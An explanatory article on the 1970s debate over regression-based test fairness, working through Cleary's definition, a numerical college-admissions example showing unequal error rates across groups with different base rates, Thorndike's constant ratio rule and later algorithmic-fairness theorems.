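# Unequal error rates across groups with different base rates: the 1970s critique of regression-based test fairness

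## Selection tests and the regression definition of fairness

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, American psychologists and education researchers disagreed about what makes a selection test fair to different groups of people. Much of the disagreement was about a definition that T. Anne Cleary published in *Test Bias* (1968). Cleary worked at the Educational Testing Service, which runs the SAT college entrance test. She called a test unbiased if a single prediction line forecasts later performance without consistently overestimating or underestimating it for any group. Critics showed that a test can meet this standard and still reject capable people more often in one group than in another, when the groups differ in the share of members who would succeed. They proposed several rival definitions, and machine learning researchers arrived at some of the same ones about forty years later.

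### The four outcomes of a selection decision

Colleges and employers use tests because they cannot watch every applicant at work before choosing. The test score, or some combination of scores, is the predictor, usually written X. The criterion, written Y, is the later performance the institution wants to predict, such as first-year grades for a college or supervisors' ratings for an employer. The test's validity is the correlation between X and Y. The cutoff is the test score above which the institution selects applicants, and the pass mark is the level of the criterion that counts as success, such as a C average.

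A pass mark is crude because it groups someone who barely passes with someone who excels. In *Bias in Selection*, a 1972 report for the American College Testing Program, Cole accepted this because many institutions themselves reward a minimum level of competence with a degree or continued employment.

The two thresholds divide applicants into four cells. In an invented group of 200 applicants, half would reach the pass mark if selected, and the cutoff admits 80 of the 200.

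| | Selected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 64 (true positives) | 36 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Would fail | 16 (false positives) | 84 (true negatives) | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The top row holds the 100 people who would succeed. The test selects 64 of them, so the true positive rate is 64% and the false negative rate is 36%. The second row holds the 100 people who would fail. The test selects 16 of them, so the false positive rate is 16%. The first column holds the 80 selected people, and since 64 of them succeed, the success rate among the selected is 80%. Machine learning researchers call this the positive predictive value. The totals at the edges give the base rate, which is the share of the group that would succeed (100 of 200, or 50%), and the selection rate (80 of 200, or 40%).

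An applicant who could do the work has most reason to care about the top row. An employer looks first at the left-hand column because it has to work with the people it hires. Moving the cutoff trades one kind of error for the other. A higher cutoff rejects more of the applicants who would fail, but also more of those who would succeed.

In practice, rejected applicants never get the chance to show what they would have done, so the 36 and the 84 are estimates. Cole starts from the averages, spreads and correlation of X and Y in each group, assuming that the institution knows these from past experience and that both measures follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

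### Testing after the Civil Rights Act of 1964

Many American companies introduced employment tests in the 1950s and early 1960s. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then made the effects of these tests a legal matter. Title VI barred discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, including most universities. Title VII barred employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that tests came under scrutiny at once, and that research on how to measure unfairness mathematically surged between 1966 and 1976.

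Among students who entered Georgia's public colleges in the fall of 1963, white men averaged 419 on the verbal part of the SAT and Black men 265, on a scale from 200 to 800 (Angoff 1971, *The College Board Admissions Testing Program*). An institution that applied one cutoff to such a pool could turn away most Black applicants without asking about race. In 1968 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reprinted a Harvard Business School study's remark that Black applicants suspected employers of having used tests as an excuse to disqualify them, and that this suspicion put them at a disadvantage whether or not it was justified. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests in 1969.

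However, a gap between groups' average scores was neither sufficient nor necessary for bias, according to the technical report that Angoff edited. Two groups may score differently because they differ in what the test measures, for instance after years in unequal schools. In that case, as the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993) later put the objection, defining bias by averages would attribute to the test a gap that schooling caused. Testing specialists therefore looked for a definition that compared scores with something outside the test.

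### Cleary's definition

The definition had already appeared in a research bulletin, Cleary's *Test Bias* (1966). A test is biased for a group if, in predicting the criterion it was designed to predict, "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup". The prediction comes from a regression line, the straight line that gives the average performance expected at each test score. Its equation is Ŷ = a + bX, where X is the test score, Ŷ is the predicted performance, a sets the height of the line and b is its slope.

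Suppose a college predicts grades on a four-point scale from a test score X, using Ŷ = 0.8 + 0.003X. A student who scores 500 has a predicted average of 2.3. Some students with that score will earn 3.0 and others 1.6, and these errors are no sign of bias as long as they cancel out within each group. But suppose the members of a small minority group average 0.3 of a grade point below the line at every score. Those who score 500 average 2.0 instead of 2.3, and those who score 600 average 2.3 instead of 2.6. This is called overprediction, because the group does worse on the criterion than the common line predicts.

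The opposite error, underprediction, worried critics of testing more. A college that uses a regression line that is too low for a group will pass over people who would have done better than predicted, and Cleary noted that her term "biased" might connote "unfair" particularly in this case. A common line can also be too low for a group's low scorers and too high for its high scorers if the two groups' own lines differ in slope and cross.

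Before Cleary defined fairness for the test as a whole, she and a colleague, Thomas Hilton, had looked for biased questions, meaning questions on which a group did unexpectedly badly given its results on the rest of the test. They concluded that any discrimination in the Preliminary SAT, a shorter version of the exam, did not come mainly from particular sets of questions. Comparing scores with grades can reveal a bias that runs evenly through all the questions, which comparing questions with one another would miss.

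However, the method assumes that the grades are unbiased. If instructors mark Black students down, the regression line reflects that bias, and a biased test may look fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise the possibility that the SAT is biased, but less so than college grades. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported in 1993 that most testing specialists had nevertheless come to prefer the regression definition.

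### SAT scores and grades at three colleges

Much of the earlier evidence on race and the SAT came from Black colleges. Cleary reported that at eight of them the median correlation between verbal scores and first-year grades was about .5, similar to the figures for other students. But a correlation measures only how closely grades track scores within one group, not whether two groups have the same regression line. Comparisons between Black and white colleges had a further weakness, since colleges differ in many ways besides the race of their students.

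Cleary therefore needed Black and white students at the same college, and she had trouble finding them. Administrators and faculty tended to overestimate how many Black students they had, and several colleges turned out to have too few for the analysis. Most colleges also kept no record of race. At the first college in the study, a state-supported institution in the East with about 5,000 male students, two people independently looked through the photographs in the identification files, and a third judged the cases on which they disagreed. If the judges still could not agree, Cleary counted the student as white. She then checked the result against a list from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and reclassified one student.

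The second college was also in the East, with about 10,000 full-time students, and the third was in the Southwest. At the first college, Cleary used three samples: all the Black students, white students matched to them by curriculum and class, and a random sample of white students. Programs may grade differently, and the matching helped keep such differences from being mistaken for differences between races.

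Cleary predicted grade averages from SAT scores, adding high school class rank where a college could supply it. She then used analysis of covariance to test whether the groups' regression lines differed by more than chance. She found no significant difference at the two eastern colleges. At the southwestern college the lines did differ, and the common line overpredicted the grades of Black students. By her definition, the SAT was slightly biased there in favor of Black students. Temp (1971) later studied thirteen colleges in *Test Bias* and found that equations suited to white students predicted Black students' grades about right or too high.

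At two of the three colleges, Cleary had adequate data for fewer than 100 Black students, according to Angoff. A sample of that size can easily miss a modest difference between two regression lines, so the null results in the East are weak evidence that the lines were identical. Cleary drew no general conclusion, since three colleges could not represent the full range of American colleges. The study did count against the most common fear of the time, that the SAT understated the ability of Black students.

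### Guion's definition and the use of group membership

The industrial psychologist Robert Guion took up the same question for hiring. In *Employment tests and discriminatory hiring*, Guion (1966) says that unfair discrimination exists when people who are equally likely to succeed on the job have "unequal probabilities of being hired". Like Cleary, he starts from what a selector can estimate in advance, and both hold that people with the same prospects should get the same treatment.

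The two definitions can still give different results. Cleary's concerns the average performance of people with a given score, while Guion's concerns their chance of reaching the pass mark for performance, which also depends on how much performance varies around the regression line. If it varies more in one group than in another, two applicants can have the same expected rating but different chances of success. Guion's standard is also harder to check, because an employer can see whether the people it hired succeeded, but nobody can observe a probability of success. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that estimating one at the time of hiring takes a sophisticated model.

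Whether a selector must know an applicant's group to meet the regression definition depends on the data. If the groups share one regression line, the selector can use the same prediction equation and cutoff for everyone. If the scatter around the line is also the same in every group, this procedure satisfies Guion's definition too.

If the lines differ, a blind procedure violates the definition. The institution must then use a separate equation for each group, as Cole explains, and select the applicants with the highest predicted performance. The cutoffs X₁ and X₂ for the two groups have to correspond to the same prediction:

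a₁ + b₁X₁ = a₂ + b₂X₂

In the example above, the majority's line is 0.8 + 0.003X and the minority's is 0.5 + 0.003X. A college that wants a predicted average of at least 2.3 must set the cutoff at 500 for the majority and 600 for the minority. Of two applicants who both scored 550, it would admit the one from the majority and reject the one from the minority. If the minority's line were the higher one, the same rule would give the minority the lower cutoff.

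Differences in slope also affect the cutoffs. Suppose instead that both groups average 2.3 at a score of 500, but that the minority's line rises only half as fast because the test predicts less well for that group. To reach a predicted average of 2.6, majority applicants need 600 and minority applicants 700. Cole objected to this result. The regression definition puts applicants at a disadvantage because the test is weak for their group, whereas one might expect an institution to lower the cutoff where it is less certain.

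The statistician Richard Potthoff had a more basic doubt about separate equations. In a 1966 monograph that Angoff's volume reviews, he observed that they give group membership a weight in the prediction. He found this questionable when the group is defined by something that should have no bearing on success, as race should have none on success in college. He preferred to find out which characteristics of the students accounted for the difference between the lines and to study those directly.

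Cole judged that the studies available by 1972, especially those of college admissions, very rarely showed the pattern many writers had feared. In that pattern, the minority regression line runs parallel to the majority's and above it, so the majority's equation underpredicts the minority's performance on the criterion. One of the more common patterns was a pair of similar lines, with lower minority averages on both the test and the criterion. Where the lines coincide, the regression definition permits a single cutoff for both groups, even though that cutoff produces different false negative and false positive rates in each.

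## Why a single cutoff produces unequal error rates

Cleary's critics in 1971 focused on this last pattern, as Hutchinson and Mitchell recount. Case B, a worked example in Cole's report, shows how large the difference in error rates can be. It matches a case in a 1971 paper by the educational psychologist Robert L. Thorndike.

### Case B

A college has 100 places and 500 applicants, 400 from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. Test scores follow the normal distribution in both groups, on a scale where the standard deviation is 1. The majority averages 0 and the minority averages −1. The criterion also has a standard deviation of 1, and one line predicts it for everyone:

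Ŷ = 0.5X

The test's validity is 0.5 in both groups, and the pass mark is a criterion score of 0. Neither group does better or worse than the regression line predicts, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition.

The base rates follow from the regression line. The majority's average on the criterion is 0, exactly at the pass mark, so half of its members would succeed. The minority's average is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, half a standard deviation below the pass mark, so in a normal distribution 31% of its members would succeed. The college therefore has about 231 applicants who would succeed, 200 from the majority and 31 from the minority.

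Since the same regression line applies to both groups, the college can admit the 100 highest scorers, which sets the cutoff at 0.71. About 24% of the majority (96 people) and about 4.4% of the minority (4 people) score above it. Cole gives 4.5% for the minority.

An applicant who scores exactly 0.71 has a predicted criterion score of 0.355. Actual performance varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.866, so the pass mark lies 0.355/0.866 = 0.41 standard deviations below the prediction, and about 66% of people with this score perform above it. The calculation does not use the applicant's group, so the last person admitted has the same 66% chance of success in either group.

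Calculating the error rates also requires the share of each group that would clear both thresholds. Cole read these shares from published tables of the normal distribution for two correlated variables. In the majority, 18.3% would clear both, or 73 of 400 people. Since 200 majority applicants would succeed, the true positive rate is 73/200, or about 37%. In the minority, only 3.2% would clear both. That is about 3 of the 31 people who would succeed, so the true positive rate is about 10%.

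| Case B, one cutoff at 0.71 | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 31% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 4% |
| Chance of success at the cutoff | 66% | 66% |
| Success rate among the selected | 76% | 74% |
| True positive rate | 37% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 63% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 11% | 2% |

A majority applicant who could do the work is three and a half times as likely to get in as a minority applicant who could do it. The false positive rate is also higher for the majority. One in nine majority applicants who would fail is admitted, compared with one in sixty minority applicants who would fail. Admitting these applicants is also an error, but it benefits them, at least at first.

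Overall accuracy does not show these unequal error rates. The college makes the right decision about 63% of majority applicants and 71% of minority applicants, so by that measure the test works better for the minority. This is because most minority applicants would fail if admitted, and the test rejects nearly all of those.

### Where the difference comes from

The error rates differ because scores are distributed differently in the two groups. A score of X is e^(X + 0.5) times as common in the majority group as in the minority group, or about 0.6 times at a score of −1, 1.6 times at 0 and 4.5 times at 1.

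At any given score, the chance of success is the same in both groups, because they share one regression line and one amount of scatter. It is 28% at a score of −1, 50% at 0 and 72% at 1. Excluding the applicants who would fail therefore removes the same fraction of each group at each score, and the majority's share of those who remain still rises steadily with score. The majority applicants who would succeed average 0.40 on the test, and the minority applicants who would succeed average −0.43. Any cutoff will accept a larger share of the majority applicants who would succeed than of their minority counterparts.

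The same reasoning applies to the people who would fail. They average −0.40 in the majority and −1.25 in the minority, so the false positive rate is also higher in the majority. If both groups have normal score distributions with equal spread but different averages, and people with the same score have the same chance of success in either group, then the higher-scoring group has higher true positive and false positive rates at any common cutoff, whatever the pass mark.

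A computed example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses almost the same base rates, 50% and 30%, and a calibrated score, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same probability in both groups. The group with the higher base rate again had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate at every common cutoff.

The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 report on a federal employment test, contains the usual diagram of this argument. Test scores run along the bottom and job performance up the side. Each group's applicants form an oval cloud that tilts upward to the right, since people with higher scores tend to perform better. In Case B the two ovals have the same shape, but the minority group's oval is one unit further left and half a unit lower, and they overlap over much of their area.

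A vertical line at the cutoff and a horizontal line at the pass mark divide the plot into four parts. The upper left contains people who could do the work but score below the cutoff. The minority's oval lies almost entirely to the left of the cutoff, so nearly all of its members who could do the work are in the upper left. The majority's oval extends well past the cutoff, both above and below the pass mark. A more valid test makes the ovals narrower, which leaves fewer people in the upper left and lower right.

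The National Academies' committee insisted that the effect comes from low scores, not from race as such. Cole's calculations support this. When she exchanged the groups, so that the 400 majority applicants averaged −1, the cutoff that fills 100 places dropped to 0.10. The college then admitted 63% of the minority applicants who would succeed and only 28% of such majority applicants. The same arithmetic would raise fewer complaints if low average scores were as common in large groups as in small, disadvantaged ones.

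Some later writers took this mechanism as a reason to distrust error rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a 2018 paper on algorithms that predict risk, calls it infra-marginality and argues that most legal and economic ideas of fairness concern the margin, that is, whether the last person accepted meets the same standard in every group. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the cutoff, including people far from it, so it changes with the shape of the group's distribution even when the standard stays fixed. In Case B the standard is 66% for both groups, so on this view the college has treated them alike. The calculation is not in dispute, but Cole judges fairness by a capable applicant's chance of admission before the scores come in, which is 37% or 10% depending on the group.

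### An identity that ties the error rates together

The four outcomes of selection constrain one another in a way that can be stated without assumptions about normal distributions or regression lines. The base rate is p, the true positive rate is TPR, the false positive rate is FPR, and the success rate among the selected is PPV, for positive predictive value.

Of all the people in a group, a share p × TPR would succeed and gets selected. A share (1 − p) × FPR would fail and gets selected. Among the selected, failures and successes stand in the ratio (1 − PPV) to PPV. So

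(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and, rearranged,

FPR = TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV × p/(1 − p)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a paper on scores that predict reoffending, gives the equation in this form, with one minus the false negative rate in place of TPR. The equation reproduces the table's values for Case B. For the majority, p/(1 − p) is 1, and 0.365 × (0.236/0.764) × 1 = 0.113. For the minority, p/(1 − p) is 0.446, and 0.104 × (0.264/0.736) × 0.446 = 0.017.

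Suppose a college requires the same success rate (PPV) among the people it selects from each group. Then (1 − PPV)/PPV is the same for both groups, and the ratio of FPR to TPR must be less than half as large in the minority as in the majority. The college can therefore equalize the true positive rates or the false positive rates, but not both. This holds for any selection method, including interviews and guesswork, as long as the base rates differ and some of the selected people fail.

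However, the identity does not show which rates will differ or in which direction, so the comparison of score distributions above is still needed. The identity's condition also differs slightly from Cleary's. Her definition requires equal performance at each score, whereas PPV averages over everyone above the cutoff. In Case B, admitted majority applicants average 1.30 on the test and admitted minority applicants average 1.12, because the majority has more members far above the cutoff. The two groups' success rates are therefore 76% and 74%. Chouldechova makes the same point about calibrated scores in general.

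### Two regression lines through the same data

A test can predict equally well for two groups and yet give lower scores, on average, to equally good performers in one of them. Many people find this hard to believe. If Ŷ = 0.5X holds for everyone, they may wrongly infer that X = 2Y also holds for everyone, and therefore that people who perform alike must score alike.

The step is invalid because the regression line gives only the average performance of people with a certain score, not each person's exact performance. The average score of people with a certain performance is taken over different people and has its own line. Thorndike mentioned this second line almost as an aside, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, and Darlington and Cole later based their rules on the idea.

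In Case B the second line is

- majority: X̂ = 0.5Y
- minority: X̂ = −0.75 + 0.5Y

The slopes are equal, but at every level of performance the minority scores on average three quarters of a standard deviation lower on the test. Suppose a majority member and a minority member would both reach a criterion score of 1. The majority member is one standard deviation above the majority's average performance of 0, and the minority member is one and a half above the minority's average of −0.5. With a validity of 0.5, each person's expected test score is only half that far above their group's average test score, which is 0 for the majority and −1 for the minority. The expected scores are therefore 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for the majority member and −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 for the minority member. With the cutoff at 0.71, the majority member has a 40% chance of admission and the minority member has a 13% chance.

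If two groups share a regression line and differ by m in average test score, equal performers from the two groups differ by an average of (1 − r²)m in test score, where r is the validity. The National Academies' committee used this quantity to calculate how many points an employment service would have to add to minority scores to give equally good workers the same distribution of scores. Because r is squared, the gap between equal performers shrinks slowly as validity rises. At a validity of 0.3, 91% of the original gap remains. At 0.5, 75% remains, and at 0.7, about half remains.

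Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, called the difference between the two regressions a basic fact of statistics and noted that Darlington had recognized it in 1971. But they found a series of later papers that treated an equal regression of performance on scores as evidence that a test measured the groups in the same way. They suspected that psychologists commonly confuse the two regressions.

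Economists met the same problem in studies of pay. They can test for discrimination against women by asking whether men earn more than equally qualified women, or whether women are better qualified than men with the same pay. Goldberger (1984), in *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination*, reviewed several data sets in which the two answers conflicted, although discrimination would seem to imply a yes to both. Among 272 faculty members at the University of Illinois in 1976, men earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications, which suggests discrimination against women. But women had published about two fewer articles per five years than men with the same salary, which suggests the opposite.

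Goldberger then found that the right regression for estimating discrimination depends on how the data arose. If the recorded qualification is a noisy measurement of a true one, the ordinary regression overstates discrimination when men have the higher average qualifications, and the reverse regression understates it unless employers set pay without any random element. If productivity depends on the recorded qualification itself and on other things unrelated to sex, the ordinary regression is correct even though the qualification predicts productivity imperfectly. More salary data of the same kind would not remove the need to choose between these assumptions.

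A selection test raises a narrower question, because counting the capable applicants who are rejected doesn't require inferring a hidden cause. Both lines in Case B accurately describe the same 500 people. An institution that wants to predict an applicant's performance needs the first line, while an applicant who could do the work and wants to know the chance of getting in needs the second.

### The effect of validity

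A more valid test makes the gap smaller. To compare tests of different validity, we can keep the 100 places and the groups' performance from Case B, with base rates of 50% and 31%. If each test satisfies Cleary's definition with a single regression line, the difference in average test scores is no longer fixed at 1 but equals the difference in performance, 0.5, divided by the test's validity. A weak test must therefore separate the groups' average scores more widely than the groups differ in performance.

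| Validity | Gap in average test scores | TPR, majority | TPR, minority | FPR, majority | FPR, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 32% | 2% | 17.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 37% | 10% | 11.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 41% | 21% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 45% | 34% | 0% | 0% |

At a validity of 0.3, a capable majority applicant is about seventeen times as likely to be selected as a capable minority applicant, and at 0.7, twice as likely. Real tests tend to have validities toward the low end of the table. The federal test that the National Academies' committee examined had an average validity of about 0.3 after statistical corrections, and its validity was between 0.2 and 0.4 for about 90% of the jobs studied.

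Going from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the true positive rate by nineteen percentage points for the minority and nine for the majority. This supports Cole's view that capable applicants and institutions both gain from better tests, though a better test does not help applicants who must take the existing one.

### When the gap disappears

The committee named two conditions under which a test can be fair both in predicting performance and in selecting equal performers: prediction is perfect, or all groups have the same joint distribution of test score and performance. Darlington had found nearly the same two exceptions in 1971 by working with correlations. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem about scores that state a probability. Three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates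 are equal: the score is calibrated in each group, successful people have the same average score in both groups, and unsuccessful people have the same average score in both groups. They also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the data are close to one of these two situations.

A short proof by Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, needs little more than averages. Give each person the probability of success that goes with his or her test score. Within a group, the average of these probabilities must equal the base rate p. Let A be their average among the people who succeed, and B their average among those who fail. Then

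p = pA + (1 − p)B

Suppose that A and B were the same in both groups. Write the equation once for each group and subtract, and the result is

p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(A − B)

If the base rates differ, A − B has to be 1. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, everyone who succeeds must have had a probability of 1 and everyone who fails a probability of 0. The test in Case B is far from that. A is 58% for the majority and 41% for the minority, and B is 42% and 26%, so A − B is about 0.16 for the majority and 0.15 for the minority.

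The theorem is about averages. Equal error rates at every cutoff would make the averages equal, so the theorem rules that out, but two groups with oddly shaped score distributions could still have equal error rates at one particular cutoff by coincidence. This cannot happen with normal distributions like those in Case B.

Even perfect prediction leaves part of the gap. In the last row of the table, the test predicts performance without error, but the true positive rates are still 45% and 34%. The college has 100 places for 231 capable applicants, so it admits only the best of them. The majority's capable applicants exceed the pass mark by more on average, so a larger share of them get in. If the college had room for all 231, it could lower the cutoff to the pass mark, and both groups would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. Perfect prediction therefore guarantees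 equal chances to two people with the same performance, but it guarantees equal chances to everyone above the pass mark only when the cutoff is also at the pass mark.

An easy way to equalize error rates is to ignore the test. If the college in Case B held a lottery for its 100 places, every applicant would have a 20% chance of admission, regardless of group or ability. But only 46% of those admitted would succeed, compared with 76% under the single cutoff.

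Equal base rates do not guarantee equal error rates. In the theorem, they make it possible to satisfy all the conditions, for instance by giving everyone the same score, but a particular test may still fail to satisfy them. Suppose a test has no validity, and the minority averages one standard deviation below the majority on it for reasons unrelated to performance. The two groups perform equally well, and the regression line is flat and identical for both, so the test is fair by Cleary's definition. If a college nevertheless used the cutoff of 0.71, it would admit 24% of the capable majority applicants and 4% of the capable minority applicants. No sensible college would use such a test, but a test with a validity of 0.1 or 0.2 can produce a similar gap.

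### Unequal validity

Error rates can also differ because the test is more valid for one group. Suppose two groups have the same average score, spread and base rate of 50%, but the validity is 0.5 for the majority and 0.25 for the minority. A single cutoff at 0.84 admits the top 20% of each group. Of the applicants who would succeed, it admits 31% of the majority and 26% of the minority. Of those who would fail, it admits 9% of the majority and 14% of the minority. Lower validity gives the minority higher rates of both false positives and false negatives, whereas in Case B it had more false negatives but fewer false positives.

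Under the regression definition, these groups need separate cutoffs, 0.73 for the majority and 1.46 for the minority, to fill 100 places from the same pool of 400 majority and 100 minority applicants. The true positive rates are then 36% and 10%, almost exactly as unequal as in Case B, although the two groups are equally able and score equally well. Cole's Case C also has equal averages and a flatter line for the minority, and she too found that the regression definition admitted very few minority applicants.

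There is some evidence of such differences, though smaller ones. The National Academies' committee examined 72 studies of the federal test, each with at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers. The average correlation between scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.15 for Black workers and 0.20 for nonminority workers. The committee was cautious about these figures because the samples were small and the supervisors might have been biased. If the groups were otherwise alike, validities of 0.20 and 0.15 would make the true positive rates differ by only about one percentage point under a single cutoff. Under separate regression lines, with the same 400 and 100 applicants for 100 places, the rates would be 26% and 17%.

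## Thorndike's success ratio and Einhorn and Bass's equal risk

Two papers from 1971 responded to Cleary by proposing different rules. Robert L. Thorndike wrote about "culture-fairness" in the Journal of Educational Measurement, and Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass wrote about discrimination in employment testing in Psychological Bulletin. Hutchinson and Mitchell credit both papers with objecting that Cleary's definition ignores the unequal false positive and false negative rates of groups with different base rates. This is a fair description of Thorndike's objection in later terms, although he compared other quantities. It describes Einhorn and Bass's objection poorly, because their rule leaves the error rates in Case B unchanged.

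### Thorndike's comparison of groups

Thorndike thought a difference between groups' average scores could not show whether a test was fair. He wanted to judge the inferences institutions drew from the scores, and asked for "fair use of the test scores". On this view, an institution could use different cutoffs for different groups even if the groups shared a regression line.

In a City University of New York dissertation, *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection*, Su (1976) quotes Thorndike's case against the regression definition. If two groups share a regression line but differ considerably in average test score, a common cutoff is fair to individual members of the lower-scoring group. In Thorndike's view, it is still unfair to that group as a whole, because the group falls further behind the other in the share that qualifies on the test than in the share that would succeed.

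Case B, the college with 100 places for 500 applicants, fits this description. The minority's base rate is 62% of the majority's, but under the single cutoff its selection rate is less than a fifth of the majority's.

Thorndike compares the number of people selected with the number who would succeed. Neither is an error rate, but they differ only because of errors. False positives count only among the people selected, and false negatives only among those who would succeed. In Case B the minority has 28 false negatives and one false positive, while the majority has 127 and 23. The minority's selection rate therefore falls short of its base rate by a much larger proportion than the majority's does.

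Thorndike also remarked, too strongly, that his definition and one based on individuals' predicted performance "will always be in conflict". They do conflict for groups like those in Case B, and Su reports Thorndike's observation that the discrepancy grows with the gap in average test scores and shrinks as validity rises. The two definitions agree, however, in Case A, another of Cole's examples, where the minority averages one standard deviation lower on the test but performs as well as the majority, so its regression line lies above the majority's. Both definitions then set cutoffs of −0.16 for the minority and 0.84 for the majority, and select 20% of each group.

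### The constant ratio rule

Thorndike's own rule is now usually called the constant ratio rule. If s is a group's selection rate and p its base rate, the cutoffs must satisfy

s₁/s₂ = p₁/p₂

In Cole's illustration, half of one group and 80% of another would succeed, so the selection rates must be in the ratio 50 to 80. The rule divides the places in proportion to the number of capable applicants in each group. Case B has 100 places for 231 capable applicants, so each group gets about 43 places for every 100 of its capable applicants. That gives 87 places to the majority and 13 to the minority.

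Cole calculated that cutoffs of 0.78 for the majority and 0.11 for the minority produce this result. They select 21.6% of the majority and 13.3% of the minority, compared with 23.9% and 4.5% under the single cutoff. The other figures in the table follow from the same normal distributions.

| Case B | Majority, one cutoff | Minority, one cutoff | Majority, constant ratio | Minority, constant ratio |
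|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Places | 96 | 4 | 87 | 13 |
| Chance of success at the cutoff | 66% | 66% | 67% | 53% |
| Success rate among the selected | 76% | 74% | 77% | 63% |
| True positive rate | 37% | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 11% | 2% | 10% | 7% |

Under either procedure, the college can expect about 76 of its 100 students to succeed, and the constant ratio rule lowers the expected number by less than one. The rule closes most of the gap in true positive rates, but a capable minority applicant still has a 27% chance of admission, compared with 34% for a capable majority applicant.

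The remaining gap arises because the rule counts everyone selected equally, whether or not they will succeed. A group's selection rate divided by its base rate equals its true positive rate divided by its success rate among the selected. In Case B this quotient is 0.43 for both groups, as Thorndike requires, but the minority's true positive rate and success rate are both lower, so a larger share of its places goes to people who will fail.

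The rule also does not depend on which members of a group the college picks. If the college drew lots for the minority's 13 places, about four of the 13 would succeed instead of eight, but the selection rates would still be in the required ratio.

Lewis made a related objection in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness* (1979), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, which selected and trained air traffic controllers. The constant ratio rule takes no account of validity, so an employer can satisfy it while hiring people from two groups with very different chances of success. In the earlier example of unequal validity, where the two groups score and perform equally well on average, the rule selects 20% of each. Of those selected, 78% of the majority and 64% of the minority would succeed. Lewis expected the group with the lower chance of success to drop out of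 training more often, which could cause a new dispute later.

Cole considered the same feature an advantage because it stops an institution from selecting mostly from the group whose performance it predicts better when many members of the other group could succeed. Cole was concerned with who gets a chance, whereas Lewis was thinking of what happens to people after selection.

The gap in chances of success between the last applicants admitted from each group widens when a common regression line would overpredict the minority's performance, as it did at Cleary's southwestern college. If the minority in Case B averaged one standard deviation below the majority on the criterion as well as on the test, its base rate would be 16%, and the constant ratio rule would give it seven of the 100 places. The last minority applicant admitted would have a 38% chance of success, and the last majority applicant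 66%.

### The choice of pass mark

Thorndike's rule needs a base rate for each group, and the base rates depend on where the institution sets the pass mark. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* objects that, under the usual assumptions about how scores and performance vary in the two groups, a suitable pass mark can make any disparity in selection consistent with the rule.

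Case B shows how. Nothing in the table below changes except the pass mark, in standard deviations from the majority's average performance.

| Pass mark | Majority who would reach it | Minority who would reach it | Ratio of base rates | Minority places out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 69% | 0.82 | 17 |
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 13 |
| 1 | 16% | 7% | 0.42 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.27 | 6 |
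| 3 | 0.13% | 0.02% | 0.17 | 4 |

As the pass mark rises, the ratio of the minority's base rate to the majority's falls smoothly from almost 1 toward 0. So whenever the minority's selection rate is lower than the majority's, some pass mark makes the ratio of base rates equal the ratio of selection rates, which satisfies Thorndike's rule. Even the single cutoff, which gives the minority four places, satisfies the rule if the college defines success as a performance 2.9 standard deviations above the majority's average, which about one majority applicant in 500 would reach. Thorndike wrote that the lower-scoring group would do worse on the test than at any specified level of performance, but at a pass mark of 3 in Case B, it does better on the test.

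This matters more when the institution can choose its pass mark freely. A college that awards degrees to everyone with a C average already has a pass mark, and it would struggle to defend one that almost nobody reaches. An employer that rates its workers on a scale has no such natural threshold, and moving the pass mark from 0 to 1 in Case B would cut the minority's places by a quarter.

The same note proposes that if an institution can accept 20% of all applicants, acceptable performance should be the level that 20% of all applicants could reach. In Case B this puts the pass mark at 0.76, and the college admits 22% of the majority and 10% of the minority. Selection rates then equal base rates, so each group has as many false positives as false negatives. The proposal also avoids a paradox that Petersen and Novick raised in 1976 about applying the rule to rejected applicants. But it makes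 "acceptable" depend on the number of places. If the college had only 50 places, the pass mark would rise to 1.2, although the work would be no harder.

### Thorndike's doubts about the criterion

Hutchinson and Mitchell introduce the critics of 1971 with an objection from Thorndike that has no direct connection with error rates. He called the earlier discussion of fairness oversimplified because it took the available criterion to be "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". His objection concerns the grades and ratings used as the criterion, and it applies to his own rule as much as to Cleary's.

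Each of the three adjectives corresponds to a different way a criterion can fail. A criterion can be irrelevant in the sense that it leaves out much of what makes a good student or worker, as first-year grades or supervisors' ratings may. Statistics on tests and grades cannot reveal this because they contain nothing else to compare the grades with.

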